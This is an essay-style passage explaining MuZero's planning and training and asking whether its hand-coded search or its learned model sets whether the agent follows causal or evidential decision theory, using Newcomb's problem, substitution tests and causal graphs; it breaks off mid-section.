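# Where the decision rule resides in agents that pair a hand-coded planner with a learned world model

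## Coded planners, learned models and the two main decision theories

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Some agents plan before each action by testing the candidates in a model of the environment and choosing the one with the best predicted result. In MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, people wrote the planning procedure by hand, but the agent learned its model of the environment from data.

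Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will follow. In its two best-known schools, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent weighs possible outcomes by their probability, but the schools differ in which probability it should use. Under CDT, the agent evaluates an act by what it would cause, while under EDT, the agent evaluates an act by what to expect given that it performs the act.

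A planning agent also computes what would happen if it took an action. The meaning of "if" in that calculation is the agent's counterfactual semantics. It may refer to an association in the data, such as the one between carrying an umbrella and meeting rain, or to the effect of an intervention, such as handing someone an umbrella, which does not cause rain.

### Planning with a model

Planning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, which *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) sets out compactly. At each step the agent observes a state and selects an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted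 future rewards if the agent follows that policy from there on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.997, MuZero's setting for Atari video games, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 74% of its undiscounted value.

An agent with a model can estimate the value of an action before taking it. The planner is the hand-written procedure that proposes actions, queries the model for their consequences, and picks the best action. The learned model is the trained network that predicts those consequences as states, rewards or values.

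The simplest planner would try every sequence of actions up to some length and keep the one with the highest predicted total. This soon becomes impractical. With Atari's 18 possible actions, there are already almost 1.9 million sequences of five steps. MuZero instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a small part of the tree of possibilities and concentrates on branches that have looked good so far.

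### How MuZero chooses an action

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari games and matched the best existing program at Go, chess and shogi, without being given the rules of any of them. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the design among the major families of deep reinforcement learning.

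MuZero's networks compute three functions:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a block of numbers from which the search starts: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). In Atari the input consists of the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
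- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The search uses the probabilities p, called the policy prior, to decide which actions to try first. The part of f that produces v is the value network, whose estimate replaces deeper search. A hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not contain enough information to redraw the screen or list the pieces on the board. The dynamics function is deterministic, so the same hidden state and action always lead to the same predicted reward and next hidden state.

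At every move, MuZero builds a search tree with s⁰ at the root. Each branch is a candidate action, and it leads to a node holding the hidden state that g computes for that action. For each branch, the search stores a visit count N, a mean value Q, a prior probability P, and the predicted reward and next state. Each pass of the search consists of selection, expansion and backup.

Selection starts at the root and descends. At each node s the search takes the action a with the highest score:

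score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + P(s, a) × [√N(s) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))] × [c₁ + log((N(s) + c₂ + 1) ÷ c₂)]

Here N(s, a) counts earlier passes through action a, and N(s) is the total over all actions at that node. The Q term favours actions whose simulated results have been good. The rest of the formula favours actions with a high prior, and it shrinks as an action's visits increase. The constants c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652 keep the last bracket between 1.25 and 1.29 throughout a search of 800 passes.

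Suppose action A has a prior of 0.7, 20 visits and a mean value of 0.50, while action B has a prior of 0.3, 5 visits and a mean value of 0.45. A scores about 0.71 and B about 0.76, so the next pass goes through B, although A has the higher mean value so far.

Expansion begins when the descent reaches an action the search has not yet tried from the current node. The search calls g once to get the reward and the next hidden state, calls f once to get the prior and value of that state, and adds the new node to the tree.

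In the backup step, the search updates each action on the path from the new node to the root. For each action, it sums the discounted rewards that the model predicts from that action to the new node, then adds the new node's discounted value estimate v. It averages this total into the action's running mean Q and increases the visit count by one. Because reward sizes vary widely between games, the search rescales Q to between 0 and 1 before using it in the selection score.

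MuZero makes 800 such passes per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then chooses by the visit counts at the root:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) ÷ Σ N(b)^(1/T), where the sum runs over all actions b

The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. During Atari training, T falls from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If one action has 40 visits and the only other action has 10, the first is chosen with probability 80% at T = 1, 94% at T = 0.5 and 99.6% at T = 0.25. The search visits actions with high predicted value more often, so choosing by visits is roughly choosing by value, with some influence from the policy prior. With unlimited passes, searches of this family converge on the policy that is best for a single agent according to the model they search.

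### How MuZero trains

MuZero produces its own training data. Copies of the agent play using a recent version of the networks and store their observations, actions, rewards and search results. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced a model's training data. For MuZero, this is the whole agent, including its search, running on slightly older parameters.

A training step draws a stretch of stored play. The representation function encodes the observations up to some moment, and the dynamics function then steps forward five times. The actions that enter it during training are the ones that the agent really took, whereas the actions that enter it during search are hypothetical. At each step the training procedure compares the networks' predictions with these targets:

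- **Reward.** The target is the reward that the environment paid at that step. Board games have no rewards before the end, so MuZero drops this term for them.
- **Value.** In board games the target is the final result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. In Atari it is z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν, with n = 10. The u terms are the next ten observed rewards, and ν is the value that the search estimated for the position after them.
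- **Policy.** The target is π, the distribution of visits from the search that the agent ran at that step. DeepMind (2020) puts this in plain words: the policy estimate predicts the previous search outcome.

The loss for a stretch of play adds up the errors over all steps k from 0 to 5:

loss = Σₖ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalises large parameters θ, and training adjusts all three functions together to bring the total down.

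The observed rewards and final results used in the targets come from the environment, while the policy target and, in Atari, part of the value target come from the agent's own search. The search improves on the policy prior, the prior is then trained to match the search's output, and the next search starts from the improved prior. A variant, MuZero Reanalyze, also reruns the search on earlier play with the latest parameters and uses the new result as the policy target in 80% of training updates.

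The loss penalizes wrong predictions along the paths the agent took, and He and colleagues found that trained models are less accurate on policies that depart from those paths.

### AlphaZero, which has the rules

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, plans in nearly the same way with a model that nobody had to train. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no other knowledge of the games. A single network takes a board position and returns move probabilities and a value, (p, v) = f(s), which guide the tree search. Training then moves v towards the game's result z, and p towards the visit distribution π:

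loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

AlphaZero's search uses the coded rules to compute the position after each move, remove illegal moves throughout the tree, and stop at finished games with their exact result. MuZero uses its networks instead, as Schrittwieser and colleagues explain. Its dynamics function computes the next hidden state. The search removes illegal moves only at the root, where it can check with the environment. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the policy prior, which quickly learns to avoid moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, because the network has learned to keep predicting the same value from there.

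AlphaZero's simulator applies the rules to a proposed move in the same way regardless of who makes it or why. MuZero's search uses predictions from networks trained on records of play, in which the agent made each move because its search had favoured it.

### What developers write and what training fits

Much of MuZero is ordinary code and settings that people chose. The rest comes from training, the environment or the search as it runs.

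| Part of MuZero | Origin |
|---|---|
| Selection, expansion and backup; the selection score and its constants; choice by visit counts | Developers |
| Number of passes, discount factor, temperature schedule | Developers |
| Set of possible actions, network architecture, loss function | Developers |
| Hidden states and predicted rewards (h and g) | Training |
| Policy prior and value network (f) | Training |
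| Observations, observed rewards, legal moves at the root | Environment |
| Visit counts, mean values Q, policy targets | The search as it runs, from the developers' code and the trained networks |

Q, in the last row, combines code and learning, which makes it hard to divide the agent cleanly between the two. Q is the number the planner is designed to maximize. Developers wrote the averaging that produces it, but every input to the average is a trained network's prediction.

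### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists score an act by its expected utility, the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s if a) × u(a, s)

Here s ranges over possible states of the world, and u(a, s) measures how good the result is when the agent does a in state s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why the probability has to depend on the act. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he may as well not study. He wrongly treats passing as settled, when studying makes it more likely.

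In the student's case, it hardly matters whether "P(s if a)" is read causally or evidentially, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of passing. The two readings differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after William Newcomb, the physicist who devised it.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Beforehand, a reliable predictor examined the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

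| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) lists the conditions that make Newcomb's problem a puzzle. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. After the forecast, nobody can change the contents of the boxes, and the agent has ample time to think. The forecast is equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, and the agent knows how accurate it is. The agent cares only about the money from this one occasion.

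The argument for one box is that people who take it usually find the million, while people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. The argument for two boxes is that the contents are already fixed, and taking both pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. Neal observes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

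### Conditioning and intervening

In EDT, "P(s if a)" is the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a), which is the share of cases where s holds among those where the agent does a. In CDT, it is the probability of s when an outside intervention, written do(a), sets the action so that its usual causes no longer influence it.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make the difference exact. Suppose that a hidden state s, which the agent cannot see, may influence both the agent's action a and the outcome e. The joint probability then splits into three factors:

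P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a)

The middle factor describes how the hidden state influences the action. The do-operator deletes that factor and puts the chosen action in wherever a appears in the others. The two theories then tell the agent to maximise these quantities:

EDT: Σₑ P(e | a) u(e), where P(e | a) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s | a)

CDT: Σₑ P(e | do(a)) u(e), where P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(e | s, a) P(s)

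The two quantities differ only in the last factor, because EDT lets the act change the agent's belief about the hidden state and CDT does not. In shorter notation, they are E[U | a] for EDT and E[U | do(a)] for CDT, where U is utility.

In a second problem from the same paper, a parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent can pet a kitten, which is pleasant and cannot cause infection. Suppose that half of all people carry the parasite, that 80% of carriers and 20% of healthy people pet the kitten, and that petting is worth +1 and illness is worth −10. Among people who pet the kitten, 80% are carriers, so petting scores 1 − 8 = −7 under EDT. Among people who refrain, 20% are carriers, so refraining scores −2, and an EDT agent refrains. Under CDT, the probability of infection is 50% either way, so petting scores 1 − 5 = −4, refraining scores −5, and a CDT agent pets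 the kitten.

In older writing, the same story is about a genetic lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses that version to connect decision theory with statistics. In his models, each variable has an equation for how its causes determine it. Intervening on smoking means replacing its equation with a fixed value, which leaves the equation for the lesion unchanged.

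Statisticians call the lesion and the parasite confounders. For an agent with a learned model, a confounder influences both the action and the outcome and is missing from the model's inputs, since a model that receives the common cause as an input can take it into account. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws it with a confounder, labelled the agent's predisposition, that influences both the choice and the forecast. Problems in which the agent's act or policy is correlated with an outcome it does not cause are called Newcomblike.

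Philosophers have stated CDT in other ways. Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probabilities of conditionals such as "if the agent were to take both boxes, the opaque box would be empty". David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about which things depend causally on the agent's act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these versions give equivalent advice when their background assumptions hold.

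### When the two theories agree

EDT and CDT must agree when P(s | a) = P(s) for every hidden state and every act, because the two sums are then identical. Under this condition, nothing outside the act's causal reach is correlated with the act. Everitt and colleagues note that programs that play chess, Go or video games are in this kind of situation, because the agent influences its environment only through its actions and the environment has no other information about the agent. MuZero became known for its results in these domains, so its scores there are little evidence of which theory it follows.

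The theories can also assign different scores to the acts and still recommend the same one. If the pleasure of petting the kitten rises from +1 to +7, EDT scores petting at −1 and not petting at −2, while CDT scores them at +2 and −5, so both recommend petting. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) shows that both theories also recommend switching doors in the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a prize behind one of three doors. In either case, an observer who sees only the final choice could not tell which theory was used.

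EDT and CDT can also agree because of what the agent already knows. When both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent and the agent sees the million, taking only one box gives it no new information. MacDermott and colleagues show that EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

Ellery Eells extended this idea to the original problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires cause both the choice and the forecast, and the agent knows its beliefs and desires, then the choice adds no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT recommends two boxes. This argument is called the tickle defence of EDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objections that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, that some do not base their choices on them, and that a predictor may know more about how the agent decides than the agent does. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023)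 examines a refined version of the defence, in which the agent's leanings shift as it deliberates, and concludes that this version cannot reconcile the theories without further, questionable assumptions.

Neal argues that both theories can also recommend taking only the opaque box, if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in full. The agent then cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, and if it is simulated, its choice causes the million to be there. He finds that the theories conflict when the predictions are good but far from perfect, as present-day methods could deliver, and in that case he sides with CDT.

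### Which component decides?

Everitt and colleagues point out that agents following either theory maximise the same expression, Σₑ Pₐ(e) u(e), where Pₐ(e) is the probability of outcome e "if" the agent does a. EDT uses P(e | a) for this probability, while CDT uses P(e | do(a)).

In general terms, MuZero's planner proposes actions, receives predicted rewards and values for them, and favours the action for which these are highest. The predictions are numbers without a label showing whether they estimate E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)].

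Estimating the two quantities requires different evidence. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could estimate the evidential quantity by recording what similar agents observed, did and received when they faced the problem. To estimate the causal quantity, one would assign actions to such agents from outside, at random, so that no predictor could foresee them. MuZero learns from a record of its own choices, which come from its search with some random variation.

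An agent's decision rule is the rule that in effect maps its information to its choice, whatever components produce it. In MuZero, the search code feeds each hypothetical action to a model learned from training data, and the model predicts the consequences. The policy prior and value network guide the search and limit its depth. The planner maximises a predicted value. Which of these components determines whether that prediction is causal or evidential?

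## What it means for one component to set the decision rule

A component sets an agent's decision rule if replacing that component alone can move the agent from the choice CDT recommends to the choice EDT recommends, or the reverse. The formula that both theories use shows which replacements could do this.

### One formula, two probabilities

Both theories score an act by

EU(a) = Σₒ Pₐ(o) × u(o)

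where Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives this as the general definition of expected utility. EDT uses P(o | a) for Pₐ(o). CDT, in the version that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, adds up the probabilities of all the states in which a would lead to o.

Briggs (2014), in *Lecture 3*, works through Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right about 90% of the people who take one box and 90% of those who take both. If the two groups are equally large, the joint probabilities are:

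| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Takes both boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

EDT uses the proportions within each row. Among people who take one box, 90% (0.45 ÷ 0.50) find the million, and among people who take both, 10% do.

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

CDT adds up the columns. The box is full with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%, whatever the agent does.

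- One box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- Both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

The 50% figure doesn't affect CDT's advice, because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the probability that the box is full. EDT's advice does depend on the predictor's accuracy, but the accuracy only has to exceed 50.05% for taking one box to score higher. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor barely better than chance creates a Newcomblike problem.

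Suppose a developer writes a planner whose only instruction is to get a predicted payoff for each act and choose the act with the highest payoff. With no change to its code, the planner takes one box when connected to a model that returns $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, and takes both boxes when connected to a model that returns $500,000 for one and $501,000 for both.

### The substitution test

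This comparison is half of a substitution test. The tester picks a problem on which EDT and CDT disagree, keeps the planner, swaps the model, and records whether the agent's choice changes. The tester then restores the original model, swaps the planner, and again records whether the choice changes.

The test should allow only certain swaps, because a planner that chose the lowest payoff would change almost any decision, and so would a model that returned random numbers. The replacement planners should all maximise expected utility on some reading of "if", and the replacement models should all be accurate about either P(o | a) or P(o | do(a)).

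The result depends on what passes between the two components. If the model returns a finished payoff for each act, swapping the model changes the choice, as above, but swapping one thorough maximiser for another, such as exhaustive comparison for tree search, does not. The model could instead hold the whole joint table and a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The planner then has to extract Pₐ from these. A planner that conditions on the act takes one box, and a planner that intervenes on the act may take both, so swapping the planner can change the choice. Everitt and colleagues define agents of this kind, giving each an environment model that includes a hidden state and the agent's own future actions. They obtain causal and evidential agents by applying different value formulas to that model.

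The model still has some influence over a planner that intervenes. The do-operator is undefined without a causal graph, and more than one graph fits the same four probabilities. In the usual graph, the agent's predisposition influences both the choice and the forecast. In another, an arrow runs from the choice to the contents of the box, so the box is full with probability 90% under do(one box), and the intervening planner takes one box.

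| Planner | Model | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest forecast | Evidential forecasts | One box |
| Picks the highest forecast | Causal forecasts | Both boxes |
| Conditions on the act | Joint table with either graph | One box |
| Intervenes on the act | Joint table; predisposition causes choice and forecast | Both boxes |
| Intervenes on the act | Joint table; choice causes contents | One box |

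MuZero belongs in the first two rows. Its networks return a reward and a value for a proposed action, and the search has no joint table to condition on or intervene in.

The tester also has to specify in advance where one component ends and the other begins. A developer could wrap the joint table in a small function that conditions on the act and returns a payoff, and count that function as part of the model. The agent would behave the same, but the tester would now attribute to the model a step previously attributed to the planner. In agents such as MuZero, the natural boundary is the output of the trained networks.

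### Where Savage, Jeffrey and Lewis put causal information

Decision theorists had to settle a similar question about their formulas: if causation matters to a choice, which term should carry it?

Savage treated an act as a function from states of the world to outcomes, and weighted each outcome by the unconditional probability of its state. This works only if the states are independent of the acts, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes this requirement in its account of an adequate decision matrix. Briggs gives figures for a student who is tempted not to study and has a 60% chance of passing. Not studying is worth 5 if the student passes and −5 if the student fails, while studying is worth 3 and −7. With "pass" and "fail" as the states, not studying has an expected value of 1 and studying has an expected value of −1.

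Suppose the student lists different states: a 40% chance of passing either way, a 40% chance of passing only with study, and a 20% chance of failing either way. Skipping then scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1, and studying scores 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−7) = 1. The averaging is the same as before. The causal information came from whoever listed the states. Briggs notes that Savage's framework has no good way to state the independence requirement in terms of probability.

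The redrawn states are simple examples of what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses, the causal hypotheses in his version of CDT. He weighted these hypotheses by ordinary, unconditional probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causal decision theory, this approach builds causality into the states, so the formula needs no special causal probabilities.

Richard Jeffrey, whose theory is the standard form of EDT, dropped the division into acts, states and outcomes. He treated all three as propositions under one probability function, and valued an act by how good the news would be that it is performed. His formula contains no causal information, but it requires a probability for each act. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi objected that an agent should not assign probabilities to acts while it is still deciding among them. The agents of Everitt and colleagues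 also require these probabilities. Their environment model must give every available action a probability above zero, since they could not otherwise condition on it.

James Joyce proved a representation theorem, which shows that preferences meeting certain conditions fit the maximisation of some expected utility. The theorem yields causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) depending on how one interprets its probabilities, so knowing that an agent maximises expected utility is not enough to tell which theory it follows.

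Savage and Lewis both rely on well-chosen states, so the planner can use a plain weighted average. In MuZero, nobody chooses the states by hand, and no term in the training loss requires the hidden states to be independent of the agent's act.

### Planner, model or pair

The argument that the planner sets the decision rule starts from the premise that such a rule turns beliefs and utilities into a choice. In these agents, only the planner compares acts and picks one. The model supplies beliefs, and two agents can follow the same rule with different beliefs, just as two CDT agents may disagree about whether a drug works. On this view, the developer sets the rule by writing the planner.

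The premise that the model supplies only beliefs is weak, because the model may also forecast payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a belief about whether the box is full does not favor any decision theory, but a payoff forecast for "if I take one box" depends on a choice about what to hold fixed. When a trained network returns such a forecast, the planner does not make that choice.

Those who assign the rule to the model can argue that CDT and EDT share a formula and differ only in Pₐ. In an agent like MuZero, the planner receives forecasts that already depend on Pₐ and does not compute Pₐ itself. Whatever determines Pₐ therefore determines which theory the agent's choices fit. Everitt and colleagues come close to this view when they remark that Savage's formula needs a specification of the environment that settles whether to act evidentially, causally or otherwise.

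This argument fails for agents whose planner queries a joint distribution, because that planner helps compute Pₐ. It also leaves out the choice of which query the planner makes. Everitt and colleagues find that EDT extends to sequences of decisions in two ways, depending on whether the agent treats its next action or its whole future policy as evidence, and a planner could be written for either.

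A third position is that only the planner and model together have a decision rule. On this view, a planner's "highest forecast" has no causal or evidential meaning until one knows what the forecasts estimate, and a stored distribution does not determine a choice until a planner queries it. This is correct in general, and the five rows of the table support it. But once the boundary between the components is settled, the substitution test can still show that swapping one changes the choice and swapping the other does not. If the planner only ranks finished forecasts, the model determines whether the agent follows CDT or EDT.

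### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott and colleagues offer a notation that separates the planner's contribution from the model's. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable. A mechanised causal graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how that variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

In Newcomb's problem, the ordinary nodes are the choice, the forecast and the utility. An arrow runs from the policy to the choice. Another runs from the policy to the mechanism of the forecast, because the predictor bases the forecast on the kind of agent it faces. The vague "predisposition" in the earlier graph is no longer needed.

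Each decision theory is then an operation on the graph. EDT conditions on the choice. The choice is evidence about the policy, the policy about the forecast, and the forecast about the money, so EDT recommends one box. CDT intervenes on the choice, which cuts the arrow from the policy. The choice then carries no information about the forecast, so CDT recommends both boxes.

An agent could also evaluate its policy instead of its single choice, and do so without first updating on what it has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call such theories updateless. Functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent rival to CDT and EDT, is updateless and also uses a different notion of causation, on which changing the output of an algorithm changes it wherever the algorithm runs. Combining the options gives six theories:

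| Theory | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on choice | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Intervene on choice | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Intervene on choice, logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Condition on policy | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Intervene on policy | One box | One box | Defect |
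| FDT | Intervene on policy, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box after seeing that it is full. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents with the same source code each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection.

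In the last column, updateless CDT and FDT both intervene on the policy and differ only in the graph they use. In updateless CDT's physical graph, the shared source code causes both agents' policies, so changing one doesn't affect the other, and the agent defects. In FDT's logical graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to its twin's, so the agent cooperates.

The notation also shows which planner swaps a given model allows. An evidential planner needs only a model of associations, while a causal planner needs a model of interventions on the choice. An updateless planner needs a model that includes the policy itself as a variable. The dynamics function in MuZero takes actions, not policies, as input, so a developer who wanted MuZero's search to evaluate policies as such would have to change the model too. FDT faces a further obstacle, since MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can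 yet explain, even in principle, how an agent would learn the effects of logical interventions from observation and experiment.

### Does reinforcement learning follow CDT?

A disagreement over how to classify reinforcement learning began on the discussion site LessWrong, in the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). Vanessa Kosoy argued there that decision theorists are wrong to separate learning a model from deciding with it, because a model of a certain form has meaning only together with an algorithm that can learn models of that form. She wrote that if Newcomb's problem is repeated many times, any reinforcement learning algorithm ends up taking one box because that pays more. This happens even though reinforcement learning looks like causal decision theory (CDT), because the causal links in the learned model are not physical ones, and the agent comes to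 believe that taking one box makes the money appear.

Finnveden replied that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the environment, arrives at EDT's policy in most or all situations, and asked in what sense it looked like CDT. Kosoy answered that the agent's model has causal links from past actions and observations to the present observation, but no causes for the actions themselves, which the agent simply sets.

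Kosoy and Finnveden agree about what the agent does, but Kosoy bases the label on the model's form and Finnveden bases it on the resulting policy. The form cannot settle which label is right, because P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) are equal when nothing in the graph causes the action. Kosoy's agent, shown in the last row of the earlier table, intervenes on a graph where the choice causes the contents.

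Another commenter, Chris Leong, objected to Kosoy's starting point, arguing that one can use a model that treats learning and deciding as separate without believing that they are, just as one can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere whether or not space is infinitely divisible. This seems right for the substitution test, which requires only components that a developer can replace. Kosoy's argument is stronger as a warning about how the world model is trained, because a forecast fitted to a record of choices may not mean what the planner's author intended.

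Repetition also makes the evidence harder to interpret. If the predictor learns from past choices, taking one box today causes fuller boxes later, so a patient CDT agent with correct physical beliefs would also take one box. Abram Demski, replying to Kosoy, described an agent that meets the predictor so rarely, and discounts the future so steeply, that getting the extra $1,000 now outweighs the later gains. A test meant to distinguish the theories therefore needs a predictor whose forecasts do not respond to the agent's earlier choices.

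Published work has not settled on a label either. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested standard learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. The algorithms learned the action with the maximum expected utility, but that description fits either theory until one specifies Pₐ. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) holds that the theory an agent learns depends on how it updates from its data. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that agents which learn the values of actions can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose chosen actions are still the best given that the agent follows it.

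### The relabelling objection

Kosoy describes a one-boxing agent as a causal reasoner with unusual beliefs, which suggests a general objection. For any agent that maximises Σₒ Pₐ(o)u(o), we can interpret Pₐ(o) as a belief about what a would cause. Every one-boxer can then be described as a CDT agent who thinks that taking only one box causes that box to be full. We can also describe a two-boxer as an EDT agent who thinks that its choice is no evidence about the forecast. If either label can be applied this easily, it means little to say that a component sets the decision rule.

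The agent's experience may not be enough to choose between the descriptions. Kosoy discusses a blackmailer who can foresee both termites and payments, and who sends a letter only if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both. An agent that pays after receiving a letter therefore never has termites. Paying doesn't physically prevent termites, but the hypothesis that it does fits everything the agent observes.

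An experimenter can test a model in a way the agent cannot, by assigning choices at random. Suppose the model forecasts $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, and these match the average winnings of people who choose for themselves. The experimenter then assigns choices at random, after the prediction and in a way the predictor could not foresee. The averages become $500,000 and $501,000, so each forecast is wrong by $400,000. The model is accurate as an estimate of P(o | a) but badly wrong as an estimate of P(o | do(a)). This is a reason to prefer the evidential label, and it does not depend on the agent's choice in any single problem. The test does not settle the label if the model is inaccurate on both readings or if the two quantities coincide.

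Choices across a family of problems provide more evidence if the problems differ in the right ways. Raising the sum in the transparent box is not enough to tell EDT from CDT, because an EDT agent and a CDT agent that believes its choice determines the forecast both switch to taking both boxes once that sum passes $800,000.

Changing the causes works better. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's predisposition perfectly, and the predisposition matches the eventual choice 90% of the time. An experimenter then sets the predisposition by a hidden coin toss and tells the agent it has done this. An EDT agent still takes one box, because its choice is still evidence of how the coin fell. A CDT agent that believed its choice shaped its predisposition must now accept that the coin shaped it instead, so it takes both boxes.

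| Agent | Ordinary problem | Predisposition set by coin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, correct beliefs | One box | One box |
| CDT, correct beliefs | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| CDT, believes choice shapes predisposition | One box | Both boxes |

Someone who insists on relabelling the agent can add that it also believes its choice controls the coin. They will then have to attribute another false belief to the agent for each new experiment, while the evidential description explains all the experiments using only true beliefs.

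Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, formalized this kind of inference as a theorem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden variable determines which one works. The experimenter sets that variable to 1 with probability α and tells the agent α. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients when the variable is 1 and 20% when it is 0, while B always cures 50%. An agent that knows these cure rates switches from B to A as α rises past 0.5. A switch at another value would reveal different beliefs about the treatments. Richens and Everitt repeat this for many combinations of interventions to recover the causal graph and its probabilities from the agent's choices. The recovery is exact for almost all problems of the kind they study if the agent always chooses optimally. If its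 choices are slightly worse than optimal, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The theorem gives only limited help against the relabelling objection. It covers only decisions that do not alter the environment on which the utility depends, which excludes chess and Atari. It also scores every policy by the result of imposing it with the do-operator. By that standard, taking one box in Newcomb's problem is a $1,000 mistake, so an EDT agent would look like a CDT agent making an error. The method recovers the causal beliefs of an agent that already succeeds by causal standards. Levine adds that it does not show how, or whether, the agent represents those beliefs internally.

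It also assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's utility function. Levine notes that without that knowledge, many pairings of a model and a goal are consistent with the same behaviour. MuZero's developers know the rewards they specified, but its search maximises a quantity that also includes the value network's learned estimates.

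## What the hand-coded search settles

A planner that only ranks finished forecasts leaves the difference between CDT and EDT to its model, but its code still settles a good deal about how the agent decides. Whoever writes a search procedure chooses what it varies, what it holds constant, which branches are choices and which are chance, and how it queries the model. MuZero's developers chose as follows:

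| Choice in the search code | MuZero's setting |
|---|---|
| What varies | The next action and the actions after it |
| What stays constant | The root hidden state and the trained networks |
| Kinds of branch | The agent's actions and, in board games, the opponent's moves; no chance branches |
| Query to the model | The reward, next state and value that follow from a given state and action |

### Actions, sequences and policies

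MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so the root and the actions that follow it determine every hidden state in the tree. Each path through the tree is therefore a sequence of actions. The tree does not branch on what the agent might observe, so later actions cannot depend on those observations.

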